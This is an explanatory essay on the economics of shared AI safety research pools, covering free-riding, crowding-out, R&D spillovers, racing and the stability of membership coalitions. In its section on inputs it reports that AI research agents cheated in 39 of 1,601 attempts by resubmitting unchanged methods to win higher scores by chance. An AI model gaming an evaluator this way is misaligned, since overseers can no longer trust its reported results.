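# Sustaining a shared pool of AI safety research: free-riding, payments, technology transfer and membership thresholds

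## What a shared pool of AI safety research contains

A safety research pool is the money, staff, computing power or access to AI models that several parties commit to AI safety research whose results they share. AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Examples include training methods that make a model less likely to deceive its users and tests for such deception. The obvious members of a pool are developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, but governments and charities can contribute too. Some developers have put money into joint funds since 2023.

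The case for pooling safety research is the same as for other joint research. Several developers need the same results, which can be expensive to find but cheap to copy, so it is wasteful for each of them to work alone. But once the members publish a result, developers that paid nothing can use it on the same terms as those that paid, so every developer has some reason to wait for the others to go first. Most arguments about safety pools rely on the terms economists use for this problem.

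### The basic terms

A good is non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less of it for others. A method for training sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes) out of a model is non-rival, since ten developers can follow it as easily as one. An hour on a particular graphics processor is rival. A good is excludable if its owner can withhold it from those who do not pay. A developer can refuse outsiders access to an unreleased model, but nobody can keep readers from a paper that is already on the open web.

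A public good is non-rival and non-excludable. The clearest example in AI safety is a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that one group's use of a benchmark takes nothing from another's, and that much of its value goes to people outside the organisation that paid for it, so private funding tends to produce too few benchmarks.

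A club good is non-rival among members, but they can withhold it from outsiders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite networks and academic journals as examples. An equivalent in AI safety would be a set of test questions that a few developers share behind a password.

The spillover of a research result is the part of its value that reaches parties who did not pay for it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment that gives a fairly direct view of one. AI agents searched for training methods to correct ten known failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique that other researchers had published in 2023. The agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score when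 they had a survey of the published literature, and 20.7% when they did not. The team ran each condition once, so the difference is only a hint of the spillover from published research.

Free-riding is using what others paid for without contributing to it. Publishers often intend their work to be used this way, so the term need not imply blame. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the software from that experiment so that others could use it to align their own models. A rival that downloads it and gives nothing back is free-riding in the economist's sense, but Anthropic presumably has no complaint.

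Economists expect too little safety research to be done because of spillovers and free-riding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the costs are fixed and come upfront, before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, and concludes that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied. It also says that a law requiring AI companies to insure one another through a mutual would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research, which would amount to a compulsory pool.

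A developer's safety research benefits customers and third parties as well as rivals, in ways the developer cannot charge for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the developer does not pay for the harm to the victim. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, and finds that it may underinvest in safety because those firms do not fully compensate it for the surplus. A pool can only address the benefits that pass between developers. Even if members share the pool's costs fairly, they have little commercial reason to count harm to third parties, so a pool without free-riders could still be too small.

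### What members put in

The inputs are rival and excludable. A researcher who works on the pool's project in March is not working on her employer's, and a dollar can be spent only once. Blomquist and colleagues say the same of computing power, research funding and specialised talent. Access to a model is a slightly odd case because copying the model file leaves the original intact, but every query uses computing time, and the developer can cut off access at any time.

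Members can therefore count one another's contributions, and a member that falls out with the rest can withdraw its own. But a member can't take back a published result. A developer that leaves the pool keeps everything published so far and loses at most its say over future research, which is a large part of why leaving is tempting.

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which has begun to change which input is scarce. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The team also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for the same tests. The agents' best method beat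 the best human method on all seven failures the researchers attempted, after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding graphics processors, which would pay one researcher for less than a working day. The team acknowledges that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Even if the agents' result is heavily discounted for this, researchers' hours seem unlikely to be the main constraint on this kind of work.

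Computing power and model access then matter more. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early, unreleased version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a behavioural audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Only Anthropic could supply the early version, so even a charity with plenty of money and excellent staff could not have run the trial without Anthropic's cooperation. For some projects, a developer's most valuable contribution may therefore be access that no other party can buy elsewhere.

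This research still needs people. Somebody has to choose or build the benchmark that the agents improve against, and somebody has to watch the agents. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The result also covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The experiment gives no reason to think that staff have become less important for research where human judgment is the only check on whether an answer is right.

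### What comes out

Nearly all the outputs are non-rival, but some are easier than others for members to keep from outsiders. A pool can offer its members something that free-riders don't get only if it can withhold some of its outputs. The table lists the outputs from hardest to easiest to withhold.

| Output | How members can withhold it | What reaches outsiders anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | By delaying publication | The whole result, once it appears |
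| Open-source evaluation tools | By keeping later versions or fresh test questions private | The released code, permanently |
| Reports of vulnerabilities | By circulating them among members before a fix exists | Whatever outsiders find for themselves |
| Unpublished know-how | By saying nothing | What staff carry with them to a new employer |
| Safety-trained models | By keeping the model's files and controlling access | The model's visible behaviour |

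Evaluation tools are not a pure public good. Petri, an open-source program that stages adversarial conversations with a model to see whether it misbehaves, is free for anyone to run. But a test loses its value as models improve, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* stresses that test makers must keep updating their tests for the most capable models, at rising cost. A pool could publish last year's questions and reserve this year's for members. Holding some questions back also has a scientific justification, since a developer that trains against a known test may improve its score without improving the model. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from their agents for this reason.

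Vulnerability reports raise a different issue, because keeping them secret can itself be a safety measure. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model to ignore its rules, it helps attackers before it helps anybody else. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says that interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is safer unpublished because adversaries could use it to get around the defences. A pool therefore has a legitimate safety reason to keep such reports among its members. But a developer outside the pool may have the same flaw in its model, and its users are then exposed because the developer did not pay.

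Know-how is everything a team learns but never writes up, such as which methods failed and which settings mattered. A team can easily withhold it, but handing it over takes a lot of work, even when a fellow member has paid for it. A safety-trained model is easier to deliver because the developer can sell access by the query. If the developer releases the model's files openly, however, it permanently gives up control over access, and anyone can use the model as freely as a published paper.

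### Finding a method and applying it

Non-payment is only one of the ways in which a party can let a pool down. The economist Scott Barrett sorts public goods by how the efforts of separate parties combine, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his later book *Why Cooperate?*. He writes about countries, but the classes carry over to companies. If party $i$ contributes $q_i$ and $Q$ is the amount of the good that everyone ends up with, the simplest versions are:

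- aggregate effort: $Q = q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n$
- single best effort: $Q = \max(q_1, \dots, q_n)$
- weakest link: $Q = \min(q_1, \dots, q_n)$

Cutting greenhouse gases is an aggregate-effort good, because a tonne cut anywhere counts the same. Knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine is a single-best-effort good. The March of Dimes, a private American charity, paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, which countries around the world then used. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the virus can return from any country that fails to eliminate it.

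The polio vaccine and the polio eradication campaign belong to different classes of good, although they concern the same disease. AI safety research has the same split. A single team may find a method that makes models less deceptive, so the discovery is a best-effort good. Protection from deceptive models requires every developer to apply the method, so it is closer to a weakest-link good. Work in between, such as searching for jailbreaks, looks like an aggregate-effort good, because each additional contributor finds a few more.

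Barrett's scheme gives the most ground for optimism about the single-best-effort part. If one party's own benefit exceeds the whole cost, it may well pay alone, and the rest will benefit too. If the cost is too high for one party, several can share it, as European states did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. AI Impacts (2016) put the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI in this class and expected governments to make a substantial attempt at it, provided they were not racing one another. That is a big condition, and AI Impacts also assumed that governments would lead development, which they have not.

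The weakest-link part of the pool is harder to supply, even when the benefits far exceed the costs. Barrett estimates that eradicating smallpox returned about 459 to 1, with roughly $100 million in outside assistance and benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Yet voluntary contributions were meager, and the campaign nearly failed.

The weakest-link comparison has limits. Blomquist and colleagues argue that unsafe AI development anywhere could create risks for everyone. But in a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) observes that true weakest-link goods are hard to find, and that climate policy, for example, can succeed without Monaco. AI safety may likewise be able to succeed without a small company whose model is weak. The comparison fits best if one counts only developers whose models could do serious damage, and that group changes as capabilities spread.

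A developer may fail to pay into the pool, fail to adopt its methods, or both. A free-rider that pays nothing but applies every published method still makes the world safer, and does less harm than a developer that pays its full share but skips the methods because they slow down a launch. Adopting the methods takes computing time and may reduce performance. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, but they did not measure other abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited so far.

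Withholding results from developers who don't pay is the standard remedy for free-riding in a shared pool. It may also be what makes the members a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. But it leaves the excluded developers without the pool's safety methods, which can weaken protection for everyone when that protection depends on the weakest link.

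### Where the public-good label misleads

Blomquist and her fifteen co-authors, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere, ask how far the label "global public good" fits AI safety. They are most confident applying it to the knowledge that safety research produces and to the outcome, safe and reliable AI systems, which they compare to clean air. The means of achieving that outcome, such as technical standards and the expertise to use them, may be excludable or rival. The paper is a conceptual analysis without its own data, more useful for its warnings about the label than for the rest of its argument, and it recommends a research agenda rather than policies.

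One warning is that treating safety as a good that belongs to everyone can leave no one in particular responsible for it, even though a handful of developers and states have most of the power to provide it. This counts against splitting a pool's costs equally, because the developer that creates the most risk has a stronger duty to pay than one that only benefits. Uniform safety requirements could also be unfair to poorer states that did little to create the problem, by slowing their development much as emissions limits threatened to do in climate negotiations.

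Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the label could reduce private spending, because a company that expects pressure to give its safety results away has less reason to pay for them. This is plausible, but they give no example of it happening, and some developers publish safety work without such pressure.

The most serious difficulty is what they call the safety-capability paradox. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a developer that shares it may help its rivals build better products. They regard monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as reasonably separable from capabilities. Technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising systems on tasks that people struggle to check are much harder to separate. A developer gives up little by pooling the separable work, so cooperation should be easiest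 there. A developer that would gladly pay its share of the cost of the other research may still refuse to share its findings.

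## When one developer pays for research its rivals can use

Suppose five identical developers can each pay for safety research, and no agreement binds them. Each unit of research costs its funder 1 and, once published, is worth 0.4 to each of the five, including the funder. Each unit is therefore worth 2 to the group, but a developer that pays for it alone gets back only 0.4 and loses 0.6.

The other developers' choices don't affect this. The table gives one developer's net gain when each developer either pays for one unit of research or pays nothing.

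| Other developers that pay | Net gain if it pays too | Net gain if it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Paying leaves the developer 0.6 worse off in every row. If all five refuse to pay for this reason, each ends up with 0, although each would have gained 1 if all had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

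The example assumes that the developers are all the same size and choose only once. It also assumes that each unit of research is worth as much as the one before, that a rival's gain doesn't hurt the payer, and that anyone can use a published result without effort. None of these assumptions is quite true of real developers, and relaxing them sometimes makes paying more attractive and sometimes less.

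### A developer large enough to pay alone

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) considers groups whose members differ in size. It calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from a shared good that it would pay the whole cost itself. In the running example, a unit costs 1 and is worth 2 in total, so a developer would pay for it alone only if it received more than half of the benefit.

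Suppose a research project costs 1 and produces a total benefit of 2 for five developers. One large developer receives 60% of the benefit, or 1.2, and the other four receive 0.2 each. If the large developer pays for the project, it comes out 0.2 ahead, and so does each small rival, without paying anything. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

Even a privileged group usually gets too little of the good. If each additional unit is worth less than the last, the large developer stops when one more unit is worth 1 to itself, although that unit is still worth about 1.67 to the five together.

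A developer's benefit from safety research may not grow with its size. Accidents among its customers probably increase with sales, so a large developer gains more from preventing them. But a catastrophe that discredited or destroyed the whole industry would ruin a small developer too.

### When one contributor's money replaces another's

If several developers contribute, each one's decision depends on what the others give. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed this case for consumers in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each consumer divides a budget between private consumption and a public good, and cares about the total amount of the good but not who paid for it. Under weak assumptions there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. They also proved that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors leaves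 the total amount of the public good unchanged, which is known as a neutrality result.

Nobody contributes in the running example, so illustrating this requires a different one, with five developers that each have a budget of 60. Developer $i$ spends $x_i$ on its own products, the five together spend $G$ on safety research, and developer $i$'s payoff is $x_i \times G$. Each developer does best by contributing to research until its product spending equals $G$. In equilibrium each contributes 10, so $G$ is 50 and each has 50 left for products. They would all be better off contributing 30 each, for a total of 150.

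If 5 moves from the first developer's budget to the second's, the first cuts its gift to 5, the second raises its gift to 15, and the total is still 50. The total also stays at 50 if a government taxes each developer 2 and spends the 10 on safety research, since each developer then gives 8 instead of 10. Economists call this drop in developers' giving crowding-out.

Money from outside the group works only slightly better. If a charity adds 6, each developer cuts its gift from 10 to 9 and the total rises from 50 to 51, so five sixths of the charity's money in effect goes to the developers. A subsidy on each unit of research works differently because it changes what a developer gets for giving more.

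The neutrality result holds only while everyone affected keeps contributing. If 20 moves from the first developer to the second, the first stops contributing and the total rises to 52. Concentrating money among fewer developers can therefore increase research, which fits Olson's point about large members.

Economists have questioned the assumption that contributors care only about the total provided. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) argues that it has untenable implications and that economists should reconsider why people give. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that under this assumption the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows, which plainly doesn't match actual charitable giving. Crowding-out also depends on what contributors know about one another. Barbieri and Malueg show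 that with private information it can be one-for-one, smaller or larger.

Andreoni's objection about large numbers hardly applies to a handful of developers, but his objection about motives applies better. A developer that publishes safety work under its own name may gain a reputation and attract researchers, and it gets neither benefit when a charity funds someone else's work. Crowding-out among developers is therefore probably partial, but a funder shouldn't assume that all its money adds to what they already spend.

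### Research that also helps a competitor

In the running example, a developer loses nothing when its rivals benefit. If the research makes their products cheaper or better, it may lose sales to them. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied this case with two firms that sell the same good. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the firm's own unit cost, and a fraction $\beta$ of the reduction also reaches its rival:

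$$c_i = A - x_i - \beta x_j$$

Here $c_i$ is firm $i$'s unit cost, $A$ is the unit cost without research, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the cost reductions from the two firms' own research. The cost of research rises with the square of the reduction, so each additional unit of reduction costs more than the last. The comparison is between firms that choose their research separately and firms that choose it together to maximise their combined profit. In both cases they compete when they sell.

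With linear demand, the amount firm $i$ sells is proportional to

$$(a - A) + (2-\beta)\,x_i + (2\beta-1)\,x_j$$

where $a$ is the highest price any buyer would pay. The term $2\beta - 1$ shows how firm $j$'s research affects firm $i$. It has two parts because the research lowers firm $i$'s costs through the spillover but also makes firm $j$ a tougher competitor. When $\beta$ is above one half, the first effect is larger and firm $i$ gains. When $\beta$ is below one half, firm $i$ loses.

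A firm that decides alone ignores its effect on the rival. Its own return on research is proportional to $2-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the spillover, while the two firms' combined return is proportional to $1+\beta$. With a spillover of 0.8, these are 1.2 and 1.8, so the firms do more research if they decide jointly. With a spillover of 0.2, they are 1.8 and 1.2, and the firms do less research if they decide jointly, because each had been doing research partly to take sales from the other. The dividing line is a spillover of one half, whether there are two firms or five.

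Output follows the same pattern. When spillovers are large, firms that cooperate on research also produce more, which brings output closer to the social optimum. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin restated the results for large and small spillovers in an erratum because an inverted inequality had obscured the one for small spillovers.

A published safety method that rivals can use immediately has a spillover close to 1, so the model supports pooling it. Know-how that never leaves the company has a spillover close to 0, and joint decisions could reduce spending. But the model covers only research that lowers a firm's costs, not methods that mainly protect third parties.

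The model also assumes that firms do either separate or joint research, though in practice they can do both. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* lets firms do both and finds that the two reinforce each other, because information shared in the joint work also helps each firm's private research. With two competing firms, joint work accounts for 20% to 80% of total research spending, and the share rises with spillovers. On this account, a developer that joins a safety pool has no reason to close its own safety team.

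### Doing research in order to use other people's

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm does research partly to build absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, understand it and use it. They disputed the assumption, made here so far, that every firm can use its rivals' research without effort. A firm with no researchers of its own may not know which of a hundred papers matters, or why a published method fails on its system.

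They wrote a firm's stock of useful knowledge as

$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\Big(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\Big)$$

where $M_i$ is the firm's own research, $\theta$ is the share of rivals' research that becomes available, and $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university work. The fraction $\gamma_i$ is the firm's absorptive capacity, which grows with $M_i$. Spillovers still tempt a firm to let others pay. But the more knowledge is available, the more the firm also gains from being able to use it, and the second effect can outweigh the first if the knowledge is hard to absorb.

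In the running example this could reverse the decision. Suppose the other four developers have each paid for a unit, and a developer that does no research can use only a quarter of what they publish. It gains 0.4 by paying nothing, but 1.0 by doing a unit of research itself, because it can then use everything. Universal contribution is therefore stable, as it is whenever a developer without its own research loses more than three eighths of the value of the others' results. Universal non-contribution is also stable, because no developer has a reason to prepare to absorb research that nobody publishes.

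Absorptive capacity gives a developer a reason to do research, but not to share the results or to fund a pool whose work takes place elsewhere. A pool could make better use of the effect by asking members for researchers, who would bring back what they learned.

AI agents may weaken the argument. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues already made some use of published work. If agents become good at turning papers into working methods, a developer without a safety team could absorb much more than a quarter of what others publish. This would make free-riding easier at the same time as the research became cheaper.

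### Customers who pay for safer models

A developer can also earn back safety spending from its customers. In Tsoy's model, the customers are competing firms that build products on one developer's language model. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents can damage the agencies' reputations or lead to penalties, so the agencies will pay more for a language model that causes fewer of them.

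The developer first chooses an amount of safety training, $n$, and each firm then bargains with it over an access fee. After that each firm chooses how much extra safety training to do, $k_i$, and the firms compete for sales. The avoidable accident cost on each unit that firm $i$ sells is

$$\frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{s}}$$

where $b$ is the size of the cost and $s$ is how fast training reduces it. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general training carries over to the firm's particular task.

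Each of the developer's customer firms wants a certain total level of safety training and does whatever the developer has left undone. Up to that level, extra training by the developer crowds out the firms' own training one for one. Beyond it, the firms do none of their own, and any training the developer adds makes their products safer. The developer is more likely to go beyond that level if it has many customers, because the same training serves them all.

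Bargaining reduces the developer's investment in safety. With a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, the developer collects half of the surplus that its safety work creates, so it invests as if the work were worth half as much. Fees per token (the unit of text by which developers usually charge) do worse, because they also discourage use. The firms might together be willing to pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates its own fee and takes the other deals as given. Competition, by contrast, leads the firms to do more of their own safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

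The results depend on whether rivals can use the developer's work. In an appendix, Tsoy adds rival developers and finds that competition lowers fees without changing safety investment if customers can't switch freely. But in that version, a developer's safety training improves only its own model. If rivals could copy it, customers' alternatives would improve too, so the developer could charge little for the improvement. Tsoy's analysis therefore better explains why a developer would make its own model safer than why it would publish its methods.

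Tsoy assumes that accident costs are modest compared with the value of the business, and leaves out catastrophic risk. This approach is reasonable for harms such as toxic language or bad advice. A travel agency has much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might escape human control.

### Developers that race for a prize

Spending on safety also competes with the wish to arrive first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, while safety research takes a fixed 5%. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three. If none happens, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves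 a developer's odds of winning.

Gan measures caution by the value of a month, $V$, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over the period. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone, the developers would accept further delay as long as $V$ was at least $r$, their monthly discount rate. A racing developer slows down only if

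$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and $\kappa$ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. The first term is $Nr$ because each developer bears only one $N$th of the hazard that its speed adds, much as each developer in the running example receives only a fifth of the benefit it pays for. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The second term comes from the contest for the prize.

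In the main calibration, the discount rate is 0.25% a month. The hazard externality adds 0.5 percentage points and the contest adds 7.5, so a racing developer requires a rate of about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% required under a common rule.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 50% | 75% |
| Race in which each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
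| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The race lasts 18 months, and the common rule extends the period to 69 months. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard weighs every private gain from speed, including the prize, three times as heavily against it. The average over the two orders, 65%, is a fairer summary than the 91%. It falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%.

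Gan also examines what happens when safety research becomes more productive, which is roughly what a successful pool would achieve. If safety research yielded 25% more knowledge and developers kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, which offsets about a quarter of the gain and leaves the probability at 66%. Restraint by one developer also has a limited effect. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow only part of the way, cutting capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for everyone would bring.

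In Gan's model, racing developers do too much capability research, so spillovers that weaken their incentive to pay for it are a benefit. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. This result requires every developer to publish all its findings without delay, and it ignores foreign rivals that could read them too.

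These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put 50% of their computing power into research. That choice largely determines how much the contest contributes to the 8.3%. No contest strength produces that 50% if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. Because the safety share is fixed, the model cannot predict how much a developer would choose to devote to safety research. It does show that a race can offset part of the benefit of such research.

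### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, take a broader and less mathematical approach. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They consider two companies that can each cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, or defect. If a company believes that the other will cooperate with probability $p$, it should cooperate when

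$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

Here $a$ is its payoff if both cooperate and $d$ its payoff if both defect. It receives $b$ if it cooperates alone and $c$ if it defects while the other cooperates. The inequality gives five factors that make cooperation likelier:

- high trust, a higher $p$
- shared upside, a higher $a$
- low exposure, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, so a higher $b$
- low advantage, a lower $c$
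- shared downside, a lower $d$

The running example fits this scheme if the other four developers either all pay or all refuse. Then $a$ is 1, $b$ is −0.6, $c$ is 1.6 and $d$ is 0. Paying is worse by 0.6 whatever the value of $p$, so trust alone can't make it the better choice. If a developer that let the other four pay would lose 1 in reputation or future cooperation, free-riding would be less attractive. $c$ would fall to 0.6, and building trust would then help, because paying would be the better choice whenever $p$ is above 0.6.

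Askell and colleagues recommend joint research as one of four strategies. They expect it to produce solutions to safety problems that make cooperation less burdensome, and to build trust by letting companies see who is working on what. They acknowledge that antitrust law limits such projects and that research is often hard to separate from a company's product plans. The paper has no data on whether joint research has these effects.

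The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. According to the paper, that advantage may not exist, because a latecomer can free-ride on the leader's research. The argument also assumes, as a deliberate worst case, that the companies care only about profit. Assuming a single choice is pessimistic too, because companies that deal with each other for years can reward cooperation and punish defection. Very rapid progress in AI would leave less time for that, bringing the companies closer to the one-off choice in the running example.

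Another simplification is that each company knows exactly what the other has done. This is doubtful for safety work inside a company, since an outsider can hardly tell a thorough test from a careless one. Money and researchers sent to a pool are much easier to count, so a promise to contribute should be easier to enforce than a promise to be careful.

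## Who joins a pool, and what a membership threshold changes

Suppose the five developers can sign an agreement that binds whoever signs it, but nobody can make a developer sign. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1990s in models of environmental treaties, which states are also free not to join. Two early papers are Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, and Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*.

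In the models, each party first decides whether to join. The members then choose their contributions together to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider does whatever is best for itself.

### When a coalition is stable

Let $u_{\text{in}}(k)$ be a member's payoff when $k$ parties have joined, and $u_{\text{out}}(k)$ an outsider's. A coalition of $k$ members is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

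$$u_{\text{in}}(k) \geq u_{\text{out}}(k-1)$$

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

$$u_{\text{out}}(k) \geq u_{\text{in}}(k+1)$$

Economists borrowed these conditions from research on cartels, as Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) explain in *International Environmental Agreements*. They treat profitability as a separate condition, which holds when every member does at least as well as it would with no agreement. An agreement can easily be profitable without being stable.

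In the running example, each member can pay for one unit of research, which costs 1 and is worth 0.4 to each developer. A coalition of $k$ members gains $0.4k$ from each unit, so it funds research only if $0.4k$ is at least 1, which requires at least three members.

| Members | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's net gain | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
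| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | none outside | 5.0 |

A coalition of three developers is stable. If one member leaves, the other two stop contributing, and the leaver's gain falls from 0.2 to 0. If an outsider joins, its gain falls from 1.2 to 0.6. A coalition of four is unstable because a member that leaves doubles its gain from 0.6 to 1.2 while the other three keep contributing. A coalition of all five is also unstable because a developer that leaves gets 1.6 instead of 1.0.

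A binding agreement therefore raises the total from 0 to 3.0, out of a possible 5.0. Carraro and Siniscalco point out that the decision to join is a game of chicken, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer wants the pool to exist and would contribute if it would otherwise fail, but prefers that others contribute instead.

### Who stays outside

Five developers can form ten possible groups of three, and the model doesn't determine which group joins. An outsider gains six times as much as a member, so each developer has a reason to stay out and hope that three others sign.

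This can easily go wrong if the five decide at the same moment, with no way to settle who should join. In the equilibrium where all five sign with the same nonzero probability, that probability is about 31%, and three or more sign only about 18% of the time. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because a single signature achieves nothing.

The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, raises this difficulty in a text on Barrett's model. It suggests that differences between countries help, because those that gain most are the most likely to join. Among AI developers, the companies with the most customers or the most to lose from an accident might be the ones to join. Small developers would then stay outside the pool, as Olson would have expected.

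### How much depends on the model

In the running example a member either pays for one unit or pays nothing. Barrett's model lets contributions vary and makes each additional unit cost more than the last. Party $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i = bQ - \frac{c\,q_i^2}{2}$$

where $q_i$ is its own contribution, $Q$ is the total, $b$ is the value of a unit to each party and $c$ is how fast costs rise. An outsider contributes $b/c$. A member of a coalition of $k$ counts the benefit to all the members, so it contributes $kb/c$. Putting these amounts into the condition for internal stability gives

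$$(k-1)(k-3) \leq 0$$

so no coalition larger than three is stable, whatever the values of $b$ and $c$ and however many parties there are.

In the FAO's example, ten countries have a total payoff of 38,000 with no agreement and 200,000 with full cooperation. The stable treaty has three members and raises the total to 57,200, which achieves 12% of the possible improvement. The same formulas give 0.1% for a hundred countries and 45% for five. Barrett's conclusion that such agreements achieve little is about resources that many countries share, and it applies only partly to an industry with a handful of leading developers.

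The stable number of members depends on the payoff function, so it is not always three. The FAO text lists payoff functions under which anything from no country to every country signs. Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, considers a treaty to remove carbon dioxide from the air at a constant cost per tonne, which has the same form as the running example. The stable number of members is then the cost of a unit divided by its value to one party, rounded up to a whole number. For the five developers, that is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5, which rounds up to three.

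In Barrett's simulations of a hundred countries, 80 join if a unit costs 79.5 times its value to one country, and all hundred together gain 16,400 of a possible 20,500. If a unit costs only 19.5 times that value, 20 join, and the hundred gain 16,100 of a possible 80,500. Large coalitions form where there is little to gain, so a long membership list is poor evidence that a pool is achieving much.

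Repeated dealings can widen membership. Barrett notes that under a slightly weaker assumption about which threats are credible, every country may take part, but only if each contributes less. A pool could likewise get all developers to join by requiring little from each.

The stability conditions also assume that a member who leaves expects the rest to stay. Some economists instead assume that the whole coalition collapses when anyone leaves, which makes every profitable coalition stable. In the running example, a developer that left the full pool would go from 1.0 to 0, so it would stay. Others assume that parties are farsighted and consider who would leave next. That makes large coalitions stable in some models, but it doesn't stabilize the full pool here. A developer that leaves the five-member pool can expect one more to follow, leaving three members, and it would still get 1.2 as an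 outsider, more than the 1.0 it gets by staying.

### A threshold of five

Under a membership threshold, the agreement itself stops the pool from going ahead if too few developers join. Suppose the contract binds nobody until all five have signed. Each developer is then pivotal, meaning the pool can't go ahead without its signature. If the other four have signed, a developer gains 1.0 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of them hasn't, the contract isn't yet binding, so the developer loses nothing by signing.

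This works only if the other developers would abandon the pool after a refusal, and that threat is not credible. Say four developers have signed and the fifth refuses, so the contract lapses. The four can walk away with 0, or write a new contract without the fifth and gain 0.6 each. They will presumably write the new contract. The fifth developer can work this out in advance, and it would rather have 1.6 as an outsider than 1.0 as a member.

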